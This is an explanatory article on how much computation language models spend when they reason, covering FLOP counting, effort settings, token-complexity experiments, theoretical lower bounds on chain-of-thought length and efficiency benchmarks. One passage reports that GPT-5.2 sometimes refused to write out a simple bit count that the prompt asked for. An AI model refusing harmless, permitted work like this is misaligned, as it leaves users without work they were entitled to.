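# How Efficiently Language Models Use Compute When They Reason, and Whether Near-Optimal AI Is Plausible in the Far Future

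## How a language model spends computation on an answer

A language model's compute efficiency is the relation between the quality of its answers and the computation it uses to produce them. The subject became more important after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first *reasoning model*, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, which improves its answers. Longer reasoning takes more electricity, money and time. This raises the practical question of how much reasoning a task requires, and the theoretical question of how close AI could come, perhaps in the far future, to using the least computation that would suffice. Answering either question starts with the computation needed to produce a single piece of text.

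### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For OpenAI's models, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs, one after another.

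Most of the arithmetic in running a language model is multiplication by its parameters, or weights, the numbers set during training. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Each weight takes two FLOP per token, one to multiply and one to add the result to a running sum, as *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, explains. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of weights but route each token through only a few. Only the weights a token passes through, called the *active parameters*, add to its computation, so the rule of thumb is 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters in its main network and uses 16 billion of them for each token it writes.

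The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with earlier ones and draws information from them. That work grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the cost of a token at roughly

$$C \approx 2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *n*<sub>layer</sub> the number of layers, *n*<sub>ctx</sub> the length of the text in tokens, and *d*<sub>model</sub> the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). The second term is an average over the text: early tokens have little to look back on, and the last one costs about twice the average. A standard design has about 12 × layers × width² weights, so attention costs *n*<sub>ctx</sub>/(12 *d*<sub>model</sub>) as much as the weights do. For a wide model and a short text that is small change.

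The rule of thumb counts only the work done with the weights, so it can be far too low for a small model and a long text. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, calculated the work for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with about 1.7 billion parameters. After about 16,000 tokens of text, a new token needs 1.72 billion multiply-and-add steps for the weights and 1.88 billion for attention, so the rule misses more than half the work. A model's design can limit how much attention's work grows as the text gets longer. V4.1-Flash selects 512 stored entries for each layer's long-range attention instead of using all of them. By DeepSeek's count, which gives low-precision operations less weight, lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic per token by only a quarter.

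A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning needs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, excluding attention. (In a standard model with a width of 10,000, attention would add about a twelfth.) This is twenty times the compute for an ordinary chatbot reply. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, assumed the same model size and estimated 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token reply. A 2026 overview from Epoch AI still gives about the same figure for a response. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, could do the computation for the reasoning answer in two seconds at its peak rate, or in about twenty seconds at the 10% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed.

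### Ways to spend more on one question

An ordinary language model passes every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question is, so it has to write more tokens to compute for longer. The text it writes before its answer is called its *chain of thought*. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can use earlier results in later steps.

A model can use more computation by lengthening its chain of thought, or by sampling several complete attempts in parallel and choosing among them, either by majority vote or with a second model that scores them. With parallel sampling, the computation rises in proportion to the number of attempts, while the gains depend on how often a correct attempt turns up and whether the selection step picks it. A model can also revise a finished draft after feedback from its own review or a failed test. Tree search combines these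 methods by extending several partial solutions and continuing only the promising ones. *Reasoning on a Budget* (Alomrani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods and reports that reasoning models tend to gain more from extra computation than purely parallel sampling does, since later steps can build on earlier ones.

Commercial systems combine these methods. In mid-2025 ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, reported in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* that OpenAI's o3-preview had come with separate controls for reasoning effort and the number of samples. ARC Prize also found that accuracy rose and efficiency fell steeply as developers combined methods.

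To call a tool, the model writes a request, such as to run a program or search the web, and the surrounding software executes it and appends the output to the text. Reading that output also takes FLOP, though the model can process many input tokens at once, whereas it writes tokens one by one. Agents (models that work through a task over many such calls) read so much that DeepSeek built V4.1-Flash to use only 8 billion parameters per token when reading, half as many as when writing. FLOP counts rarely include the computation done by the tool itself.

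Finally, several agents can share a task. In DeepSeek's experiments, a lead agent created teammates, gave each a part of the work and exchanged messages with them while they all edited the same files. On 172 tasks that ask for a program to be rebuilt from scratch, the share of runs that passed at least 95% of the tests after one hour and after eight rose from 13.6% to 30.0% for teams and from 12.8% to 20.4% for single agents. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary, and they compare the best team set-up it observed with the best single-agent one available. Because the comparison fixed the hours and not the tokens, it is evidence that teams get more done by a deadline, but it doesn't show whether they get more done per FLOP.

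### Reasoning models and effort settings

Before reasoning models existed, users could already get a chain of thought by asking a model to work step by step. The change with o1 was in the training, which used *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a checking procedure scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable. On problems with checkable answers, this favours any behaviour that raises the success rate, including going back over a step or abandoning a dead end.

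Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training computation to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, whereas the reasoning training probably added less than 20%. Epoch AI stresses that the estimate rests on thin data. Part of the gain came from longer answers rather than better training. With extended thinking on, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI attributed roughly half the improvement to this extra length.

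Most developers now let the user choose how long the model reasons. According to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), GPT-5 has minimal, low, medium and high settings, while the older GPT-4.1 has none and answers without a separate reasoning stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the Non-Think, High and Max modes of the same models. An effort setting changes how many tokens the model writes before it stops, but not the model's weights or the basic amount of computation per token.

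DeepSeek has published how its version works, in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The prompt begins with a line that states an effort level *b* between 1 and 100. During reinforcement learning the model attempts each problem at several levels, and the reward for an attempt with ℓ reasoning tokens includes a deduction for length, up to a cap:

$$\text{deduction} = k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

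Here *L* is a fixed reference length, *b*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest effort level in training, and *k*₀ and τ are constants. In effect, *k*(*b*) is a penalty per token that is high at low effort and low at high effort. The algorithm compares attempts only with others at the same effort level, so it never compares short low-effort answers with long high-effort ones. The best place to stop is where one more token raises the chance of solving the problem by exactly as much as the penalty it adds. If that benefit shrinks exponentially as the chain grows, which DeepSeek assumes as a local approximation, the preferred length rises linearly with *b*.

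A hard limit on tokens works differently. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, warns that a request with a small limit can use all its tokens on reasoning and return an empty answer. The answer is empty because the model ran out of tokens, not because it failed at the problem.

### What more effort buys

DeepSeek's own report gives these results for one set of weights at two effort levels:

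| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| MathArena Apex (very hard competition mathematics) | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The improvement required roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens and was uneven across the eight benchmarks. The score on MathArena Apex rose by 40 points, which was more than half of the total gain. The score on GPQA Diamond, where the model already scored near 90% at low effort, rose by 1.3 points. Extra computation helped where the model had been failing because it did too little working, but made almost no difference where it already got most questions right.

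Response lengths varied at least as much as the gains in accuracy. The average response was 4,600 tokens long on AIME 2026, an easier mathematics competition, at effort 25, and 86,100 tokens long on MathArena Apex at effort 100. By the rule of thumb, those answers took about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Settings of 60 to 80 reached most of the top accuracy with less than half the tokens used at the top accuracy, and the last step to 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times longer for marginal improvement. On agent tasks, token use rose with every increase in effort under all three software frameworks that DeepSeek compared, but accuracy flattened or dipped at intermediate settings in most cases.

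These are a developer's figures for its own product. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which tests models in simulated scientific investigations, provides one partial outside check. It ran V4.1-Flash on 84 episodes. The model solved 32 at its default effort, with at most 16,384 tokens per call, and 57 at maximum effort, with up to 393,216 tokens per call. Effort and token limit changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Comparisons between models can also depend heavily on the budget. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, led V4.1-Flash by 46 percentage points when Flash ran at the lower settings and by 17 when it ran at the higher ones.

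### Three kinds of efficiency and four yardsticks

"Efficient" has at least three meanings, and people often mix them up. *Efficiency in answering* concerns the computation a trained model uses to reach an answer of a given quality. The effort setting trades this computation against accuracy. *Efficiency in learning* concerns the data and computation needed to produce an ability through training. V4.1-Flash's main training run used 45 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the algorithm also works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, so the run took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting attention. That would be enough to produce more than a billion of the model's longest mathematics answers.

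*Efficiency of hardware* is how little energy and time a chip uses per FLOP. Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated a circuit that does only the arithmetic for one Qwen3-1.7B token, and estimated that it would use 0.89 millijoules. In their measurements, an Nvidia B300, a current data-centre chip, used between 391 and 1,120 times as much, mostly on moving data and on the overhead of being programmable. They are selling a specialised chip, and they concede that a hand-tuned software set-up might halve their advantage. Their minimum also applies only to one model in one number format, and a different model that did the task with less arithmetic would have a lower one. Better chips reduce the energy and time each operation takes, but not the number of operations a task needs.

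Even for answering alone, ranking models by tokens and ranking them by FLOP can give opposite results. DeepSeek's older V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and V4.1-Flash has 16 billion. Suppose V4-Pro solves a problem in 10,000 tokens and V4.1-Flash takes 25,000. V4-Pro uses less than half the tokens but more compute, at 9.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP against 8 × 10¹⁴. Token counts are also harder to compare across developers, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

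The dollar price of an answer depends partly on things unrelated to the reasoning. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* gives the price of a million output tokens as $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak times, so an 86,100-token answer costs about five cents or ten. Prices also include profit margins and the cost of idle chips. A higher price doesn't always mean a better answer. In ARC Prize's 2025 table, OpenAI's o3 scored 60.8% at $0.50 per task, while o3-pro scored 59.3% at $4.16.

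The time an answer takes depends on how many users share the machine. With one user, the B300 generated a Qwen3-1.7B token every 2.15 milliseconds and used 994 millijoules per token. With sixteen users, each waited 6.35 milliseconds per token, and the energy fell to 347 millijoules per token. At those rates, a 10,000-token answer takes 21.5 seconds with one user and 63.5 seconds with sixteen, although the arithmetic is identical. Running several attempts in parallel multiplies the FLOP but adds little to the wait if there are spare chips. Of the four measures, FLOP best show how much work a task requires, because they don't depend on prices or queues. Tokens are a fair substitute when comparing two runs of the same model.

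## How much computation a task needs

Counting FLOP measures how much computation one system used to produce one answer. The minimum that would have been enough is harder to determine, because a system that has already stored the answer has almost nothing left to compute. The compute a task needs is therefore defined only once we specify what the system has stored and how much help it may get with the question.

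### When the answer is already stored

An endgame table in chess covers every legal position with a small number of pieces and lists the result of perfect play from each. A program builds the table backwards, starting by marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if any move leads to a lost position, and as lost if every move leads to a won position. It repeats this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces.

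Building such a table takes a huge amount of computation, but an engine that has it on disk can choose a perfect move by looking up the position after each legal move. An engine without the table has to search possible continuations to find the same move. So finding the move takes little compute if the table counts as part of the engine, and may take a lot if it doesn't.

A hint can replace the table. In a position with 32 legal moves, a five-bit hint is enough to identify the best one, which makes the search unnecessary. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which fit in ten bits. A fair measurement has to allow no outside help on such questions, because a small amount can contain the entire solution.

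The same difficulty arises when a proof is in a model's training data. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents had produced a new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives the total output as about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the figure for a model with 100 billion active parameters, that would be 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. A later model of the same size that had memorised the proof could write it out using only the computation needed to generate its text. If the proof were 100,000 tokens long, that would be 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a million times less.

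This would not make the later model a million times better at mathematics. A fairer test is to give both systems related problems whose answers neither has stored, and see whether having the proof reduces the computation needed. The proof may well help. Sunehag describes a paper, posted the day after OpenAI's release, whose author used a language model to inspect the machine-checkable version of the proof and build a further result on it. Benchmarks need the same care, since a model that saw the questions in training can recall the answers in very few tokens.

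### Depth, grasp and grind

Sunehag's framework makes these comparisons precise by fixing several things in advance: the system boundary (what counts as part of the system), the rule for counting work, the test an answer has to pass, and the *information allowance*, a limit on the length of any extra input that comes with the task. A hint uses up the allowance, while a table stored inside the boundary does not. If *W*(*p*) is the work the system does when it receives the extra input *p*, and |*p*| is the length of that input, the least work needed to reach performance level *q* is

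$$w_q(\lambda)=\min\{\,W(p) : |p|\le\lambda \text{ and the output reaches level } q\,\}$$

where λ is the allowance. Raising λ can lower the least work but never increase it, because the minimum then covers more possible hints.

Suppose a system has to find a secret string of 30 bits and can only test candidates one by one. In the worst case it needs 2³⁰ tests, about a billion. Each bit that a hint reveals halves that number, so a ten-bit hint reduces it to about a million, and a 30-bit hint reduces it to one. These numbers apply only to one-by-one search, and a cleverer method might find the string much faster by using the structure of the program that checks candidates.

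Sunehag defines *grasp* as the set of performance levels a system can reach at each work budget with the allowance fixed. This is close to a graph of a model's score against the computation it uses, except that every system gets the same amount of help. One system has a better grasp of a task than another if it needs no more work to reach every level the other can reach, and less work to reach at least one of them. Often neither system has a better grasp, because a small model may perform better when the budget is low and a larger one when it is high. The framework doesn't rank such systems.

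A system with poor grasp can still succeed by *grind*, Sunehag's word for reaching a solution through a lot of work. In one of his examples, two versions of a model use the same computation per attempt, but one succeeds on 10% of attempts and the other on 40%. To have at least a 90% chance of success, the weaker version must be allowed 22 attempts and the stronger one 5. A benchmark that recorded only whether each version eventually solved the problem would not show this difference.

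*Depth* is the least work needed to produce an acceptable answer from a near-minimal description of it. The allowance for that description is the length of the shortest program that produces an acceptable answer on a fixed reference computer (the answer's Kolmogorov complexity), plus a small margin. An endgame table is deep, because the rules of chess fit in a short program but applying them to every position takes a long time. A random string is shallow, because no description of it is much shorter than the string itself, so the system can be given the string and only has to copy it out. Depth is more useful for long outputs such as tables and proofs than for a chess move or a number below 1,000, where the allowance may be large enough to hold the answer.

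Sunehag calls a stored component *work-reducing information* if it lowers the least work a task needs while everything else stays the same. The component can be a table of answers or a method. In one of his examples, each cell in a row holds 0 or 1, and at each step every cell becomes the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But after two steps, a cell equals its starting value plus that of the cell two places to its right, because the cell between them has been added twice and cancels. The same cancellation happens at every power of two, so after 1,024 steps the cell equals its starting value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A few lines of code can use this rule to replace the 524,800 updates with one addition and a scan along the row, whatever the starting row.

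Finding that shortcut also takes work, which Sunehag counts separately as the depth of acquiring the ability. This separation formalizes the difference between efficiency in learning and efficiency in answering. The simulation alone would not have shown that its half a million updates were unnecessary. In general, a successful run gives only an upper limit on the least work a task needs, and establishing a lower limit requires a proof that no permitted run does better.

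Sunehag does prove one general lower limit. For any system, one can define a series of tasks that have short descriptions but require work from that system that grows without limit. The proof constructs each task to make every answer the system could return within a given budget wrong, so it shows that very deep tasks exist but not that any familiar task is one of them. The framework contains no measurements of how far current language models are from their own minimum.

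### Token complexity

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried to find the minimum by experiment. They gave five models from 2024, none trained specifically to reason, 500 questions from each of three sets of mathematics problems. They asked each question 31 times, each time with a different instruction about how to write the reasoning. The instructions included "be concise", "only use numbers or equations", "do not use proper grammar", an instruction to answer in Chinese, and various limits on words or steps.

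The length of the reasoning mattered much more than its style. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a general exam, GPT-4o scored 81% with an average of 586 tokens when told to think step by step. It scored 79% with 189 tokens when told to ignore grammar, and 42% with 10 tokens when told to give only the answer. The results for most of the 31 instructions lay close to a single curve of accuracy against length.

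For individual questions, Lee and colleagues found something closer to a threshold. On one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right under almost every instruction that led it to write more than about 53 tokens and wrong under almost every instruction that led to fewer, with two exceptions among the 31. They call this threshold the question's *token complexity*. If a model writes *t* tokens on question *i*, the hypothesis is that

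$$\text{the answer is correct exactly when } t \ge \tau_i$$

where τ<sub>i</sub> is the token complexity. Their estimate of τ<sub>i</sub> is the length that best separates the right responses from the wrong ones. With these estimates, length alone correctly sorted between 90% and 97% of responses into right and wrong, depending on the model and the test.

That agreement is slightly weaker evidence for a length threshold than it seems, because a question that a model gets right under all 31 instructions, or wrong under all of them, fits a threshold perfectly whether or not length matters. The fit was also best on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the models nearly always got right. On harder questions, about one response in ten fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

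If the hypothesis holds, the cheapest way to reach a model's best accuracy is to spend exactly τ<sub>i</sub> tokens on each question it can solve and none on the others. The average number of tokens per question is then

$$T^*=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\ \tau_i<\infty}\tau_i$$

where *n* is the number of questions and an unsolvable one has infinite τ<sub>i</sub>. When the model can solve everything, this is simply the mean token complexity. Imagine a test of three questions with token complexities of 10, 50 and 300. A uniform length has to be 300 tokens to get them all right, while the ideal allocation averages 120. With a smaller budget, the best plan is to take the questions in order of token complexity until the tokens run out.

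The table gives some of their results in average tokens per question.

| Model and test | "Think step by step" | "Be concise" | Lower bound *T*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro mathematics | 586 | 415 | 121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GSM8K | 200 | 136 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, GSM8K | 212 | 169 | 42 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, MATH-500 | 373 | 287 | 143 |

Lee and colleagues summarise the savings as a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 from asking for brevity and 3.2 to 11.2 from the ideal allocation. Their full results span a slightly wider range, with the ideal allocation saving a factor of only 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Haiku on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

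Capturing all of that saving would be hard because the model would have to know each question's token complexity in advance and then write a chain of exactly that length. When the researchers had GPT-4o first guess how many tokens a question needed, it did no better than when they simply told it to ignore grammar. They came much closer to the bound with a perfect checker, which is often unavailable outside a benchmark. The checker let the model answer immediately and reason at length only if the quick answer was wrong.

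Token complexity also depends on the model as well as the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95% and 97% on GSM8K, but their mean token complexities were 42.4 and 17.9, so Haiku needed more than twice as many tokens for the same school problems. Whether Haiku also needed more FLOP is unknown, because it presumably uses fewer FLOP per token and Anthropic has not published the models' sizes.

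Lee and colleagues estimated *T*\* from 31 instructions to models with fixed weights, so it is not a limit on every possible chain, even for one model. A better instruction or further training might lower the thresholds. They tested only mathematics. The result is good evidence that these models wrote several times more than they had to, but it can't show that the remaining 18 or 121 tokens were necessary.

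### Why some chains must grow with the input

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove lower bounds on the computation a task needs. The bounds hold for every possible chain of thought within a simplified model of a transformer, the standard design for language models. This simplified model, called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), restricts how much information can move from one part of a text to another.

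If a text is cut in two at any point, a transformer computing the next token can use information from before the cut in two ways. It can carry forward a summary of the earlier part, which it processed without access to the later part, and it can use attention to fetch particular earlier tokens, chosen based on the later part. The BAPO model limits the summary to *a* bits and the number of fetched tokens to *b*, and neither limit grows with the input. The answer must be correct wherever the cut falls. The computation on each side of the cut is otherwise unlimited.

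A one-bit summary of the earlier part of a list of bits is enough to work out whether the whole list contains an odd number of ones. Working out whether it has more ones than zeros requires something like the count so far, which takes about 20 bits for a list of a million. If the list is long enough, that count will not fit in a summary of fixed size.

A chain of thought solves the problem by breaking it into steps that do fit. In one run from the experiments, GPT-5.2 went through a list of 25 bits and wrote down the number of ones and the number of bits so far: 1/1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, up to 13/25. It concluded that there were 13 ones and 12 zeros. Each step needed only the previous count and the next bit, but the chain grew with the length of the list.

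A cleverer chain can't avoid this growth. The proof by Tomlinson and colleagues assumes a chain that is very short compared with the list and constructs two lists that it can't tell apart:

1. Each reasoning step fetches at most *b* tokens, so a short chain fetches only a small part of the list. The proof works out which positions attention would favour and fills them with a fixed pattern, using equal numbers of ones and zeros overall. Everything that attention fetches is then the same in both lists.
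2. Next come 2<sup>*a*</sup> + 1 versions of the first part of the list, which differ in how many ones they have in the remaining positions. A summary of *a* bits has only 2<sup>*a*</sup> possible values, so at least two versions must produce the same summary.
3. The proof then adds an ending that gives one of these two versions a majority of ones but not the other. The model has the same summary, the same fetched tokens and the same ending in both cases. It writes the same first reasoning token, and hence the same second one, and so on to the same final answer, which is wrong for one of the lists.

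A chain fails on this construction unless it is long enough to fetch a fixed fraction of the list, so its length must grow in proportion to the list. The fraction can be tiny, because the construction only rules out chains shorter than about *n*/(2<sup>2*a*+2</sup>*b*) for a list of *n* bits. If *a* and *b* were both 10, that would guarantee only about one reasoning token for every 42 million bits. The theorem therefore shows how the chain must grow as lists get longer, but it gives no useful estimate of how many tokens a model needs for a list of ordinary length.

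The paper has similar results for other tasks:

| Task | Chain must grow at least in proportion to | A method exists whose chain grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: are there more ones than zeros among *n* bits? | *n* | *n* log *n* |
| Triplet matching: do two of *n* numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of a given number? | *n* | *n* |
| Reachability: can one get from one point to another in a network with *n* points and *m* one-way links? | *m* | *n*² |
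| Pointer chasing: where does one end up after following *k* pointers through a list? | no bound given | *k* |

The extra log *n* for majority comes from writing each count out bit by bit. Real models have tokens for whole numbers, so in practice the count takes about one token per entry. A long input doesn't always need a long chain of thought. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of the next one to look at. The model can't do all the jumps at once if there are many, but it only has to write down the entries it visits, so following 100 pointers through a list of 10,000 entries takes 100 tokens.

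### What the tests on real models found

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version) and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first three tasks, with 500 examples at each of six problem sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, or with the smallest reasoning budget for Gemini, accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning at any effort setting, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and the number of tokens rose roughly linearly with problem size. On tasks within the BAPO limits, such as finding the largest number in a list, the models used far fewer tokens, and often no more for long lists than for short ones.

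We would expect this pattern if the limits on communication were real and tight. It's weaker evidence that the chains had to be as long as they were, because the problem sizes stop at 101 and a model might count entry by entry because it learned to, not because it had to. Some of the length was clearly unnecessary. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on matching and reachability at the largest size when its internal reasoning was off and it was told to reason in 200 words, though 50 and 100 words were too few. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest matching and majority problems, and its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75%.

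A short method also doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. Without internal reasoning, GPT-5.2 did poorly on majority even when the prompt asked it to count one bit at a time. It often jumped straight to a wrong total, and sometimes refused to write out the count. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained or instructed the model not to reveal its reasoning.

The length of the chain a task provably needs also depends a good deal on how the proof simplifies the transformer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) covers transformers in which each attention operation reads a single position instead of blending many. Tomlinson and colleagues cite its result that, in this setting, determining whether a list contains an odd number of ones takes a chain that grows in proportion to the list's length, whereas the same task needs no chain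 in the BAPO setting. Real transformers match neither setting exactly, so the relevance of a proof to them depends on how closely they resemble the setting it assumes.

For most of the tasks people give to language models, nobody can currently prove a useful minimum amount of computation. Such a minimum would limit how short a transformer's chain of thought could be. If every algorithm for a problem needs at least *t*(*n*) steps on inputs of length *n*, the chain can't be much shorter than *t*(*n*)/*n*², because otherwise running the transformer would be a faster algorithm. (The *n*² allows for the work of producing each token.) But computer scientists have proven hardly any values of *t*(*n*) large enough to make this limit useful for a specific problem.

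### Tools and other architectures

The BAPO bounds apply to the number of tokens a model writes when it works alone, with a fixed limit on communication at each step. A system that doesn't meet both conditions can need a much shorter chain.

The simplest way to reduce this computation is to use a tool. If a list of a million bits is in a file, a model can write one line of code to count the ones, and a line of the same length would work for a billion bits. The program needs only a few operations per bit, whereas a model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token of a written count. Most of the saving would disappear if the model had to copy the list into its request to the tool, because it would have to generate the whole list. A comparison between systems must count the tool's computation for all of them or for none.

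Changing the architecture could also help. A model that reliably carried an exact 20-bit count in its internal summary could solve the majority task for up to a million bits in a single step. Tomlinson and colleagues mention, but did not test, looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before writing a token and might scale better. A looped model does more arithmetic per token, so it might write a shorter chain without using fewer FLOP. The proofs set a minimum number of tokens, but the minimum number of FLOP depends on the design. In a standard transformer, the minimum FLOP rises faster than the token count because, with a chain as long as the input, the computation for attention grows with the square of the input's length.

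### Answering with no chain at all

Better training or larger size can also reduce how much written reasoning a model needs. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, a December 2025 study by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested models on competition mathematics with no chain of thought. It measured their *time horizon*, which is the time people need for problems that a model solves half the time. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes and had been doubling roughly every nine months.

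So the model could solve about half the problems of that length without written reasoning. Over the same period, models also got better at using long chains of reasoning. Redwood Research guessed that with reasoning the best models had horizons of several hours on hard competition problems. It estimated that this horizon doubles perhaps every four to six months, based on measurements for software tasks by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. If that rate also holds for mathematics, models' ability to solve problems with long chains is improving faster than their ability to solve them without. This would explain how the tokens needed for a fixed problem can fall while the tokens used on the hardest solvable problems rise.

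A model still uses computation when it answers without a chain of thought. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP just to read a 200-token problem, and a larger model uses more. Part of the growth in these horizons may come from larger models, in which case the saving in FLOP is smaller than the saving in tokens. The problems also all came from competitions, and training data contains many problems of that kind, so progress may be slower on unfamiliar work. The ability is also uneven. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 was soon close to guessing on the majority task, which a person could do by counting.

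## How much current models spend beyond what a task needs

Nobody can calculate the minimum compute for most tasks, so researchers estimate the excess by comparing a long answer with a shorter correct one, or by cutting a chain of thought short and checking whether the model still answers correctly. The estimates vary a lot with the method, partly because a model can produce few correct answers per token for reasons other than wordiness.

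### Truncation, mistakes and wordiness

A model may give few correct answers per token because it runs out of tokens before answering, answers incorrectly, or answers correctly but at great length. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much each cause contributes for 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people, lists up to 250 statements that change some of their attributes if certain conditions hold, and asks about one person's final state. The prompt and response together could total at most 32,768 tokens.

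Efficiency here means correct answers per 1,000 tokens:

$$E=\frac{1000\,c\,r}{\bar T}$$

where *c* is the share of attempts that finish within the limit, *r* the share of finished attempts that are correct, and *T̄* the average number of tokens per attempt. Dividing one model's *E* by another's gives a separate factor for each of these. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% and 75% of the puzzles, but o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens and Gemini 14,416. That makes o4-mini about 2.3 times as efficient, almost entirely because its responses were shorter.

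In Kaiser and colleagues' averages, token use explains more of Gemini's poor efficiency relative to o3 than unfinished attempts do. Gemini used about 2.5 times as many tokens as o3, whereas unfinished attempts can explain a factor of at most 1.33, because at least 75% of its attempts must have finished. Kaiser and colleagues mainly blame the unfinished attempts, since Gemini was usually right when it finished but often hit the token limit. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because an attempt that hits the limit also adds nearly the maximum number of tokens to the average.

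Many of the less efficient models finished without being especially wordy but got the answer wrong, so shorter chains would not have helped them much. The models' ranking by accuracy also differed from their ranking by efficiency, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would mean the same order). GPT-5 was more accurate than o3 (92% against 89%) but used more tokens per puzzle (6,897 against 5,869).

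To compare wordiness more directly, Kaiser and colleagues counted the work in each puzzle, with one unit for each condition to check and one for each change in a statement that affects the person in question. The models averaged between 13.7 and 127.0 tokens per unit, a ninefold spread. These averages don't measure how far each model is from the minimum, because nobody has shown that a unit needs even 13.7 tokens. They also include wrong answers, which were 1.23 times as long as correct ones even excluding truncated attempts.

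For most models, *E* fell by 70% to 90% as the number of statements in a puzzle rose from 20 to 250. *E* can fall this much without any increase in waste. With 12.5 times as many statements, it would fall by 92% if accuracy held steady and tokens rose only in proportion.

Some of the wordiness seems to depend more on the model than on the puzzle. Kaiser and colleagues also ran 14 open models on school arithmetic, logical proofs and grid puzzles. The models' efficiency rankings were more consistent across tests than their accuracy rankings. The median correlation between pairs of tests was 0.64 for efficiency and 0.34 for accuracy, though both figures are rough with only 14 models.

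### Gaps between 2026 models

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares models' accuracy and token use on 100 mathematics, 60 programming and 40 science questions. The current version includes models from 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 86.0% | 4,692 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 |
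| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max | 82.5% | 83,585 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for about the same accuracy. This figure is a poor guide to the typical gap because Du and colleagues picked the questions on which token use differed most. They chose from questions that a varied group of models solved between 10% and 90% of the time. The comparison also uses DeepSeek's highest effort setting but OpenAI's medium one, and a lower setting might have kept most of DeepSeek's accuracy for far fewer tokens. DeepSeek's output for all 200 questions still cost less, at $4.70 compared with $9.50 for OpenAI's, at the prices Du and colleagues used.

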